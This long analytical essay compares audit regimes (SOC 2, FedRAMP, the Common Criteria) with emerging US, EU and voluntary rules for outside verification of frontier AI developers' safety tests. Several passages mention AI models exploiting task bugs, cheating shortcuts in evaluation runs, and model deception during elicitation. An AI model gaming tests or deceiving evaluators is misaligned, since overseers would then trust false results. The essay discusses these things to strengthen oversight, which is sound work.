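In a SOC 2 report, the provider's management writes a description of the system and asserts that the description is fair and that the controls meet the AICPA's criteria. The auditor then gives an opinion. PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, a parallel US standard, defines an assertion as any declaration about whether something conforms to the chosen criteria.

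The AICPA sets the criteria, but the provider chooses the controls for meeting them. One criterion, for example, concerns removing access from people who should no longer have it. A provider might promise to do this within a day of an employee's departure or within a week, and could receive a clean opinion either way. A customer who reads only the opinion will not know which deadline the provider chose.

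In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of the controls at a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how the controls operated over a period, commonly three to twelve months. Suppose a provider promises to back up its databases every night. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks on June 30 that the provider has set up a suitable backup system, but doesn't test whether the backups succeeded in May. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also picks nights from throughout the period and looks for the completed backups.

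SOC 2 auditors work under AT-C 205, the AICPA's standard for examinations of a company's assertion. They seek reasonable assurance that the subject is free from material misstatement, according to the practice guide *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*. This is the same level of confidence as in a financial audit, and much of the work is similar. The auditor questions staff, watches them work, inspects records and reperforms some controls. If the provider supplies a list of system changes or departed employees, the auditor has to consider whether the list is reliable enough, as a financial auditor would with a list of invoices.

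AT-C 205 also lets the auditor use the work of the provider's internal auditors, under much the same conditions as in a financial audit. The description of the tests should show where the auditor relied on tests that internal auditors had done, and how the auditor checked them. This disclosure would be useful in an AI audit, because two assessors could both report that they "examined forty evaluation runs" when one had inspected all forty and the other had inspected five and accepted an internal team's work on the rest.

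According to CPA Academy, which trains accountants, an auditor should report known or suspected fraud, uncorrected misstatements and relevant control deficiencies to the responsible party, which in a SOC 2 engagement is the provider. Customers may not learn of these matters themselves, so they depend on the auditor to reflect them in the opinion and the list of exceptions.

### Subcontractors and customers

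Many cloud services run on another company's computers. A small payroll software provider might rent its servers from Amazon and have no control over who enters the building that houses them.

The payroll provider can handle its subcontractor's controls in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the provider's system description covers the subcontractor's relevant controls, and the auditor tests them. Under the carve-out method, the description leaves those controls out and lists what the provider assumes the subcontractor does, such as guarding the building. The auditor does not test these assumed controls but does examine how the provider monitors the subcontractor. A customer who wants evidence that the building is guarded has to get the subcontractor's own report and check that it covers the same service and dates.

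The report also lists controls that customers must operate. The payroll provider may offer a second login step, for example, but leave each customer to switch it on. The auditor has not visited the customers, so if one of them ignores this list, even a perfect report gives little assurance about that customer's data.

AI systems have the same divisions. A developer may test a model with a misuse filter that another company maintains, or assume that business customers will screen their own users. An assessor who does not examine the filter or the screening should say so and state what the conclusion assumes about it. Otherwise, readers may think someone tested the whole system.

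### How to read one control in a Type 2 report

The most informative part of a Type 2 report is usually a long table near the end, where the auditor lists each control with its tests and results. The entry below, for a report covering October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026, is invented but has the usual form. The control reads: "Operations staff remove a departing employee's access to production systems within one business day."

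| Auditor's test | Result |
|---|---|
| Asked the operations manager how staff remove access | No exceptions noted |
| Read the written procedure for removing access | No exceptions noted |
| For a random sample of 25 employees who left during the period, compared the departure date in the personnel records with the removal time in the access log | Exceptions noted: for 2 of the 25, staff removed access after 9 and 23 days |

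The reader should start with the control's wording, which covers employees and production systems, the live systems that handle customers' data. It does not mention contractors or the source code repository, through which a former employee might later change the live system. The provider may have other controls for these, which the reader should look for elsewhere in the table.

The first two tests in the table, an interview and a review of the written procedure, produced no exceptions, but they show only what staff are meant to do. Without the comparison with the access log, the only test that shows what staff did, "no exceptions noted" would have meant very little.

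The sample came from a list of people who had left, and the provider's personnel department probably made that list. If the list omitted people who left during probation, none of them could have been among the 25. The auditor should have checked the list against another source, such as the payroll. Some reports describe these checks, and a customer can ask the provider about them if a report does not.

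Two failures out of 25 is 8 percent, although with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be above 20 percent. The reader can calculate this only because the auditor found exceptions. Under the AICPA's guidance, an auditor who finds exceptions reports how many items they tested and how many failed, but an auditor who finds none may leave out the sample size, so the reader may not know whether a row with no exceptions is based on five departures or fifty.

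When an auditor finds an exception, they decide whether to qualify their opinion by considering how serious it is and whether other controls limit the damage. Here, the provider might review all accounts every month, which would catch a forgotten account within about a month. If the auditor tested that review and it worked, they may conclude that the provider still met the criterion. If the review also failed, they would probably qualify the opinion. The reader should check the test results for the monthly review before deciding how much the exception matters.

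Management often adds a response, which the auditor's opinion normally does not cover. In this example, management writes that neither former employee logged in after leaving, and that software has removed access automatically since July 2026. Both statements may be true, but until someone tests them, they are no stronger as evidence than a STAR answer. The customer could ask for the two accounts' login records now and look for a test of the new software in next year's report.

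The period also ended on September 30. A provider may issue a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since then, but the letter is another statement from management. A customer who reads the report in December can conclude that the control existed, usually worked in the tested cases and twice failed for more than a week, but not that it works today or that no former employee misused an account.

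An AI developer could have a comparable control that requires two evaluators to read the logs of every successful run and look for cheating. An auditor might check 25 runs and find that 2 had no second reader, which would be good evidence about the developer's care. But even if all 25 runs had two readers, both readers could have missed the same shortcut, and the published score would be wrong. SOC 2 auditors give an opinion on controls, so an assessor who needs to know whether a score is right has to examine the score as well.

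### The allegations against Delve

A SOC 2 report is only useful if the auditor performed the tests. In 2026, anonymous accusers alleged that auditors had not done so for many customers of Delve, a startup that sells software for obtaining such reports.

In *Delve*, DeepDelver linked to a spreadsheet and audit reports that the post describes as leaked. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the accusers allege that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods ended, and that the reports marked controls as effective despite missing evidence for access reviews, logging or incident response tests. The American Bazaar quotes the post as accusing Delve of "generating auditor conclusions on behalf of certification mills that rubber stamp reports", and of fabricating evidence of board meetings and tests.

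Delve denies the claims. According to IANS Research, the company says that it does not issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It also denies supplying pre-filled evidence and describes the materials as standard templates.

These remain allegations. The leaked files would be stronger evidence than the accusers' account of their own experience, but a reader would need to know that the files are authentic and complete. A draft with a template conclusion could be innocent if an auditor later did the tests and rewrote it. An auditor could not justify signing a conclusion before June about how a control operated that month. The auditors' working papers and the dates of the final reports could show which happened.

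If the allegations are true, the software company wrote both the evidence and the conclusion, and there was no real independent examination. A customer would have trouble detecting this from a single report, because the table of tests would look normal, but comparing many reports would make it easier. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) suggests that "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations should make readers curious. It also advises customers to ask who performed the audit, whether the firm had a conflict of interest, when the testing was done and what has changed since.

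AI assessors will probably also use shared software to collect logs and draft findings. This can save a lot of work, but an assessor who signs a finding should be able to show which tests produced it and who ran them.

### Assessors' tests and providers' scans in FedRAMP

The Obama administration created FedRAMP after adopting a "Cloud First" policy in 2011, so that federal agencies would not each have to vet the same cloud service from scratch. The provider hires and pays an outside assessor. FedRAMP (2026) accepts attestations only from assessors it has recognised, and an assessor that loses recognition twice cannot regain it.

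FedRAMP is changing from an older path, Rev5 (named after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue of security controls), to a newer one, 20x. Traditionally, the assessor wrote a test plan, ran the tests and delivered a separate report. FedRAMP's *3PAO Obligations and Performance Standards* lists the contents of the complete package, which included a workbook of test cases, the report of a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in), vulnerability scan data and other test records. This is more technical evidence than most SOC 2 customers see.

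The provider still supplies some of the vulnerability scans, in which software searches computers for known flaws such as outdated programs. FedRAMP's older rules required providers to scan their operating systems, web applications and databases every month and send all the reports to the officials who authorised the service. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance advises providers to give the assessor recent scans 60 to 90 days before the expected assessment report, preferably from the latest three months and in a format the assessor's software can read.

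A provider can run a scanner honestly and still supply a misleading result, because the scanner finds nothing on a server it wasn't set to scan. An assessor therefore has to compare the scans with an inventory of the system, and the inventory with the system itself. In a proposed set of checks, FedRAMP asked whether every type of asset in the system diagram appeared in the inventory and whether the provider had supplied raw scan files. With raw files, an assessor can count the scanned machines instead of relying on a summary such as "no critical flaws".

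Providers also argue that some findings don't count, and they are sometimes right. A scanner may report a software flaw that the provider has already fixed in another way. Guidance from FedRAMP (2017) required the assessor to confirm that such a "false positive" was still one, that the provider had adequately fixed the items it had closed, and that the controls it called inapplicable did not apply. For example, a provider with no wireless network could skip the wireless controls only after the assessor had validated the reason.

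AI developers make similar decisions when they discard a run because a server crashed or because the model exploited a bug in the task. These can be good reasons, but an assessor should still ask for the discarded runs and check the reasons, starting with those where the model showed the ability the developer says it lacks.

The assessor does not have to test every control every year. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors to assess a list of controls each year for Rev5 services in Classes B to D, the three most demanding of its four classes. They must assess all applicable controls within three years, and must include any control with a negative finding in the next assessment. FedRAMP recommends testing all controls each time, but a customer who relies on a particular control should check when the assessor last tested it.

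### Automated evidence in FedRAMP 20x

On the 20x path, providers supply results from automated checks that run repeatedly. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that the path was no longer a pilot and that submissions would open on August 3, 2026 for Class A and August 31 for Classes B and C. The Class D pilot had not yet started. FedRAMP's new rules for both 20x and Rev5 become mandatory on January 1, 2027, and it will stop accepting new Rev5 applications after June 11, 2027.

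The classes differ in how much outside checking they require. A yearly FedRAMP assessment is mandatory for Classes B to D but optional for Class A, whose providers must instead meet the expectations of another security framework. Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments, says a provider can use an existing SOC 2 report to enter Class A. A Class A listing may therefore rest largely on the SOC 2 auditor's tests and be subject to that report's exceptions and carve-outs.

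The 20x requirements centre on Key Security Indicators, which describe outcomes and leave the method to the provider. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires the provider to persistently review whether its staff training is effective, including training for people in high-risk roles. A provider that records only how many employees watched a video would have trouble showing that it does this.

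FedRAMP distinguishes verification, which checks whether the provider implemented what it documented, from validation, which checks whether the implementation produces the intended result. In FedRAMP's example, the provider verifies that its firewalls have rules to block traffic, then validates that they actually block it. The provider supplies evidence of both, but the assessor must verify and validate the measures too.

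Checking the provider's measurements is harder. Suppose a provider's dashboard shows that all 400 administrators use a second login step. A script produces this figure by reading a list of accounts every night. But the provider bought another company last year, and 30 administrators from that company are on a separate list that the script does not read. The figure is wrong even though the script runs correctly.

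FedRAMP advises assessors not to "stop at the dashboard" but to trace important results from the source data through the code, thresholds and human decisions to the final report. They should also find out which systems the check covers, what counts as a failure and what the provider does after one. In the example, rerunning the script would reproduce the error, but an assessor who compared its list with all the places where administrators can log in would find the missing 30.

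An AI evaluation has the same parts. The tasks and runs are the source data, a script scores them, someone chooses a threshold, and the developer publishes a percentage. An assessor can check the percentage by rerunning the scoring script, but has to examine the script to learn whether it marks a partly successful attack as a failure.

FedRAMP warns assessors not to confuse a bad result with a bad measurement. If a provider's check finds an unprotected account, the check has worked, even though it reveals a security failure. Similarly, a developer whose tests show that its model can plan a serious attack may have an excellent evaluation team, even if the model is dangerous. An assessor who treats unwelcome results as a sign of poor testing would give developers a reason to stop looking for dangerous capabilities.

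Static evidence such as a screenshot shows only one moment, which the provider chooses. For the second 20x pilot, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* barred assessors from relying on screenshots, except to evaluate the process that made them. It also required automated checks at least every three or seven days, depending on the level of certification. A May draft (FedRAMP, 2026) kept the ban. The verification rules that FedRAMP issued in June instead have a note telling assessors to review the actual measures, including code where appropriate, and not simply documents or screenshots. The note is weaker than the ban, but an assessor who collected only screenshots would still not have done the required work.

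According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, assessors on the programme's own certification route no longer write a separate test plan and report, and they no longer recommend whether to certify the service. They summarise their work and findings for the provider, which puts the summaries in its own record. FedRAMP then decides whether to certify the service, and each agency decides whether the service suits its needs.

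Under FedRAMP, the provider presents the assessor's findings about its service but may not change their substance. The assessor must check that the provider has included the findings without inappropriate changes. The overall summary must also include failures and disputes. If an assessor lets an AI developer publish the findings, the assessor should likewise have the right to check the published version, because otherwise readers may never learn about a disagreement.

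### Microsoft's government cloud

FedRAMP's layers of review do not always produce confidence in a system. The investigative news organisation ProPublica examined the authorisation of Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of Microsoft services for sensitive government data. It drew on internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

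Microsoft's GCC High came to FedRAMP for review in April 2020, after an outside assessor and the Justice Department had reviewed it. FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams showing where data travelled and where Microsoft encrypted it, and offered to start with only the Exchange Online email platform. According to a former reviewer, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where data was encrypted and decrypted along the way.

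In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the engagement. A new team restarted it in 2024 and finished reviewing only two of the many services. A summary of the team's findings, which ProPublica reviewed, described problems with scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them promptly, and "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

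FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024. The summary noted that a refusal would affect agencies already using the product. FedRAMP attached conditions and a cover report warning agencies of unknown risks. An agency that read only the word "authorised" in the public listing would have missed this warning.

Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where possible and never received the reviewers' final criticism. John Bergin, its representative in the talks, said the company's drawings always lacked something because FedRAMP had no standard for them. This is a reasonable complaint about the criteria, though reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High but said the programme now has stronger oversight. It says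 FedRAMP's role is to ensure that agencies have enough information, not to decide whether a service is secure enough.

What the outside assessors said is more disputed. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two firms Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share criticism confidentially if they were unwilling to put it in their official reports. Coalfire did not respond to written questions. Kratos "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. Microsoft says it knows of no such private channel.

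The internal documents are good evidence that FedRAMP's reviewers lacked confidence in GCC High when the programme approved it, but they do not establish that the service was insecure. The claim about the assessors rests on a former official's recollection, and Kratos denies its substance. If that official is right, the people who relied on the assessors' reports did not know the most important fact about them. A financial auditor would have to disclose such a scope limitation, and the General Services Administration says an assessor should report such problems in a formal finding.

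Better technical tests do not rule out deception either. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee over the security of the company's cloud platform. According to ProPublica, prosecutors allege that she hid deficiencies from outside assessors and told others to conceal the system's true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which prosecutors did not charge, says it reported the matter to the government. If the allegation is true, the assessors were misled even while watching a live system. Assessors can make this harder by choosing at short notice what will be demonstrated and by running some of the queries themselves.

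### Repeating the developer's tests under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria come closest to the situation of an AI assessor who has a developer's test results and access to the model. The developer of a firewall, for example, writes a document listing the product's security functions. A laboratory evaluates the product against that document, and a national certification body oversees the evaluation and issues the certificate. Evaluators follow the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

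The requirement coded ATE_FUN covers the developer's own functional tests. The developer must supply the test plans, the expected results and the actual results. The plans must describe how to run each test and any order the tests must follow. The expected results commit the developer to a definition of success. If the expected result is that a firewall rejects a connection, and the log shows that it accepted the connection, the developer can't call the test a pass without contradicting its own plan.

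ATE_IND covers independent testing by the laboratory and has three levels. At ATE_IND.1, the laboratory tests some of the product's security functions itself. At ATE_IND.2, it also repeats a sample of the developer's tests, and at ATE_IND.3 it repeats all of them. ATE_IND.2 applies to the second through sixth of the Common Criteria's seven standard assurance packages.

Suppose the firewall's developer submits 300 tests, all with passing results. Under ATE_IND.2, the laboratory would work roughly as follows:

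1. It checks that it has received the version named in the documents and installs it properly.
2. It obtains resources equivalent to those the developer used, such as the same kind of traffic generator.
3. It repeats a sample, say 60 of the 300 tests, and compares the results with the expected ones.
4. It designs and runs new tests of its own.
5. It records both sets of tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat its own.

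If 2 of the 60 repeated tests fail, the laboratory asks the developer for an explanation. The laboratory may have used the wrong setting, in which case the test may pass on a second attempt. If the developer has no satisfactory explanation, the laboratory may have to enlarge the sample before it can trust the other results.

Repeating a sample of the developer's tests shows whether the published results are real. But if none of the 300 tests sends a message in fragments, a common way to slip past a firewall, the laboratory could reproduce every result and still not know how the firewall handles fragments. The laboratory's own tests are meant to find such gaps, for instance by varying the developer's inputs or examining functions that the developer tested lightly. Under a separate part of the standard, evaluators also search for vulnerabilities and try to exploit them.

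The rule about equivalent resources would be valuable in AI audits, because an assessor with a smaller token budget or a simpler harness than the developer's could mistake a dangerous model for a safe one.

*SD APP SW*, a supporting document for application software, lets the evaluator witness the developer's tests instead of executing them when it is more practical for the developer to construct the tests, or when suitable tests already exist. The evaluator must make sure that the tests run as the developer declared and as the evaluation requires. This is a sensible compromise if the equipment is rare or hard to move, and it could suit a developer that won't let its most capable model leave its own computers. But the developer still prepares the machine, so a witness should at least confirm which version is running and choose some of the tests.

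Repeating a developer's tests is easier for Common Criteria evaluators than for AI assessors. A firewall with fixed settings normally treats the same message the same way each time, so a repeated test either matches the developer's result or reveals a discrepancy. A language model's results vary from run to run, so an AI assessor who repeats a sample of the vendor's tests has to compare success rates, and should decide before seeing the results how large a difference would need an explanation.

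Certificates also apply to a particular version and configuration of a product. If the firewall's developer changes the code, the old certificate does not automatically cover the new version. The developer can submit an analysis of what changed and ask the certification body to extend the certificate, but a major change requires a new evaluation. AI developers can change a model's weights, instructions or filters within days of a test, and outsiders may not be able to tell from the model's name that anything changed.

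## What laws and codes require of frontier AI developers

Neither the US state laws on frontier AI nor the European Union's code of practice requires an outsider to repeat a developer's own tests, the way a Common Criteria laboratory does. California and New York let developers report their own results. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit, mostly to check whether the developer followed its own published rules. The EU's voluntary code calls for outsiders to run their own tests of the model, with two exemptions.

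The three state laws cover the same companies and the same dangers. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. "Catastrophic risk" means a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model might, for example, give expert help with a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack without human supervision.

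### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must also cover the developer's approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". On a plain reading, the developer must describe its approach to outside assessment but doesn't have to commission any.

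When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The developer with the forty hacking tasks could report that its model solved two, that it considers the risk low and that no outsider took part. The law does not require it to disclose the run logs or list all the test sets it tried.

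SB 53 gives these statements some legal weight by prohibiting developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, although it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban covers an invented score but probably not a low score honestly reported from a poor harness, so it offers little protection against weak elicitation. For an assessor, a published result under SB 53 is similar to a written representation from management.

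In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described amendments to SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law does not require them. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes a governor-commissioned report on frontier AI policy, which found that "transparency alone is insufficient".

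### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027 and closely follows California's law. It requires the same kind of framework and transparency report and has the same ban on misleading statements. Developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, while California's law requires them to describe how they "approach" it. This difference may produce more specific frameworks, but the developer is still the only required source of the results.

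The legislature's first version would have been more useful to an assessor. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The amended law does not require this, so an assessor who wants to reperform a test depends on whatever the developer saved.

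The final version of New York's RAISE Act lacks the third-party audit found in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes came after pressure from the technology industry.

Some of this could return through regulation. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the law and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". A rule on test records seems to fit that wording better than one requiring audits.

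### The Illinois audit

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

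The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to hire a third party each year for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework, issue transparency reports, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid misleading statements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The audit does not have to cover the duty to report safety incidents, which is in a different section.

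The law does not require the auditor to check test results, but an audit could still cover them in two ways. If a developer promises in its framework to run hacking tests with a budget of 100 million tokens, and the logs show that it used 10 million, the auditor should report a deviation from the framework. If the developer stated publicly that its model solved two of forty tasks, and the logs show that it solved twelve, the auditor should ask whether the statement was misleading.

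The first route depends on what the developer chose to promise. If its framework commits it only to testing models "appropriately", almost any test would comply. SOC 2 reports have the same weakness, because the provider chooses its own controls.

Another clause suggests that legislators expected more from audits. Developers may comply with Illinois law by following a suitable federal law instead, but only if the federal law requires independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". It would be hard to audit that assessment without looking at the tests behind it.

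The Act requires the developer to give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. It does not mention run logs, interviews or use of the model, so an auditor who needs these would have to argue that they are reasonably necessary, and would be wise to settle this in the contract.

The developer may also impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read material on its premises and restricting note-taking and copying. Some of these rules make sense for dangerous or secret information. But accounting standards call for auditors to keep working papers that support their conclusions, which would be hard for an auditor who could take no notes.

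The Act's independence rule bars the auditor and the developer from having a "financial interest" in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that also sells the developer consulting services would qualify as independent. The audit report must disclose the conflicts of interest of the people who worked on it.

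The Act requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In US accountancy, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally refers to the rules for auditing financial statements. The Act does not name a standard for AI audits or choose between reasonable and limited assurance. The auditor must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", but the Act does not define that term.

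The auditor's report must include its methodology and the nature of the information reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". The state's Attorney General can also ask to see the report, again with redactions. Any of the auditor's working papers that the state obtains are exempt from public records requests.

A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company the law covers, the first penalty would be less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so bad publicity may matter more than the fine.

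### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, and the voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to meet them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company that does not sign the Code may show compliance by other appropriate methods. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties, for example by requesting access to a model, since August 2, 2026.

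The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for the most capable and potentially most harmful ones. Signatories must have independent external evaluators test these models, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Such tests are stronger evidence about a model than anything the US laws require.

A signatory can avoid the external tests by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one whose compliance with the Code is already established. The comparison is based partly on benchmark performance. If the developer ran those benchmarks, its own results could excuse it from outside testing, so an assessor should check them as carefully as any other self-reported result. A new model might match an older one on general benchmarks and still be much better at breaking into networks.

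The other exemption is for a signatory that cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. An assessor should ask when the developer started looking and what terms it offered. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release. A qualified evaluator might reasonably refuse to work on such short notice.

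The Code also comes closest to defining a good test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories have to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which should minimise underestimates of the model's ability and deception by the model. Elicitation has to match what people who might misuse the model could do, for instance by giving it suitable tools, more computing time or extra training. The hypothetical developer would plainly fall short if it ran its forty tasks in a harness without a network connection. But "state of the art" changes quickly, and two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a budget of 10 million tokens still meets it.

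### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page accord. In it, the companies pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers: internal controls over a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, the external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

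The outside assessor judges whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. This resembles a SOC 2 engagement, which covers controls and not test scores.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the signatories announced no enforcement mechanism. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also sets no common method of testing. The companies say they will meet regularly to develop standards. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies already take or had already promised some of the measures, and that the accord leaves open the possibility of turning them into law.

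In December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors may therefore start work before there are standards for them to check. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

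### ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006

A developer may also point to a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI work. To earn it, the developer must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, carry out internal audits and correct the problems it finds. The standard's list of controls includes defining and documenting how the organisation tests its systems.

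ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is for the certification bodies. It covers topics including what their auditors need to know about AI and how long an audit should take. It can give a customer more confidence that a competent body issued the certificate.

Neither standard certifies a test result. In the example of the forty hacking tasks, a certification auditor might confirm that the developer has a written testing procedure, that trained staff followed it and that a manager reviewed the outcome. The auditor would not normally rerun the tasks or decide whether the model is dangerous. A certificate can cover only part of a company. If its scope includes the team that tests frontier models, it is some evidence of orderly work, much like evidence about internal controls in a financial audit.

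### What each instrument accepts as proof

| Instrument | Status | Accepted proof | Standard for the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | The developer's own summaries | None, but a ban on misleading statements |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | The developer's own summaries | None yet, but a state office can make rules; same ban |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | The developer's summaries and a yearly compliance audit | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
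| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The developer's tests and, unless exempt, outside evaluators' tests | State-of-the-art elicitation |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An outside assessment of controls | None yet; companies plan to write standards |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | A certificate for the management system | Rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 42006; none for test scores |

### Audits without a rule for enough evidence

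The biggest gap is that the Illinois law and the White House accord call for an auditor without saying how much evidence the auditor needs. Suppose two firms audit the same developer under the Illinois law. One reads the framework, interviews five employees and compares the published reports with internal summaries. The other obtains a complete list of test runs, traces a random sample to the original logs and repeats some of the tests. Both could conclude that the developer has "substantially complied". A reader could tell the two audits apart only from their descriptions of methods, and only if the developer has not redacted the relevant details.

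The Attorney General might argue that the first firm's work was too limited to count as the audit the law requires. But the law contains few criteria a court could use to judge that work, and it does not create a body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors. Until that changes, the developer and the auditor should agree in writing on the level of assurance and the evidence standard before the work begins, and the report should state both.

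California may supply some of the missing rules. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new laws there. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits. Virginia is studying whether to license such auditors. A licence could show that a firm is competent, but it would not determine how many logs the firm should read.

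*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers how to put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. It recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One contributor has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives developers' reports under SB 53, so both now work for parties with a stake in the result.

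The report also treats the level of detail in developers' frameworks as an important early choice for the state. That detail matters for audits because an auditor can check a promise to run every hacking task ten times with a stated token budget, but can hardly check a promise to test "rigorously".

The European policy think tank interface called mandatory third-party assessment arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting of the EU Code, and said opposition from industry representatives was growing. Developers are reasonably concerned that there may be too few qualified assessors, a concern California's legislators shared when they proposed waiting until 2030. The National Law Review also observes that a law that tried to prescribe every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete. That is a better argument against fixing a token budget in law than against setting rules for evidence.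 For example, a requirement to check that the developer's list of test runs is complete would apply just as well to next year's models.

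## What an assessor must be able to see and test

Current laws leave most questions about access open, so the assessor and the developer have to settle them in a contract. They should do this before the work begins, because an assessor who learns a week before launch that the developer won't hand over its test logs has little bargaining power.

The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what this means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out. A contract can be more exact. It should cover at least:

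- the claim, and what evidence would count against it;
- the model versions, settings and safeguards that the claim covers;
- the records the assessor may read and the people they may interview;
- the working days, computing budget and technical help they will get;
- the security rules, including what they may keep afterwards;
- who resolves a dispute over access, and how quickly;
- which changes to the model the developer must report, during the work and after it.

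It is easy to underestimate how long testing takes. If the assessor runs the forty hacking tasks ten times each, each attempt takes three hours, and the developer allows five attempts at once, the tests must run continuously for ten days, even if nothing breaks. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build a suitable harness or rerun failed tests.

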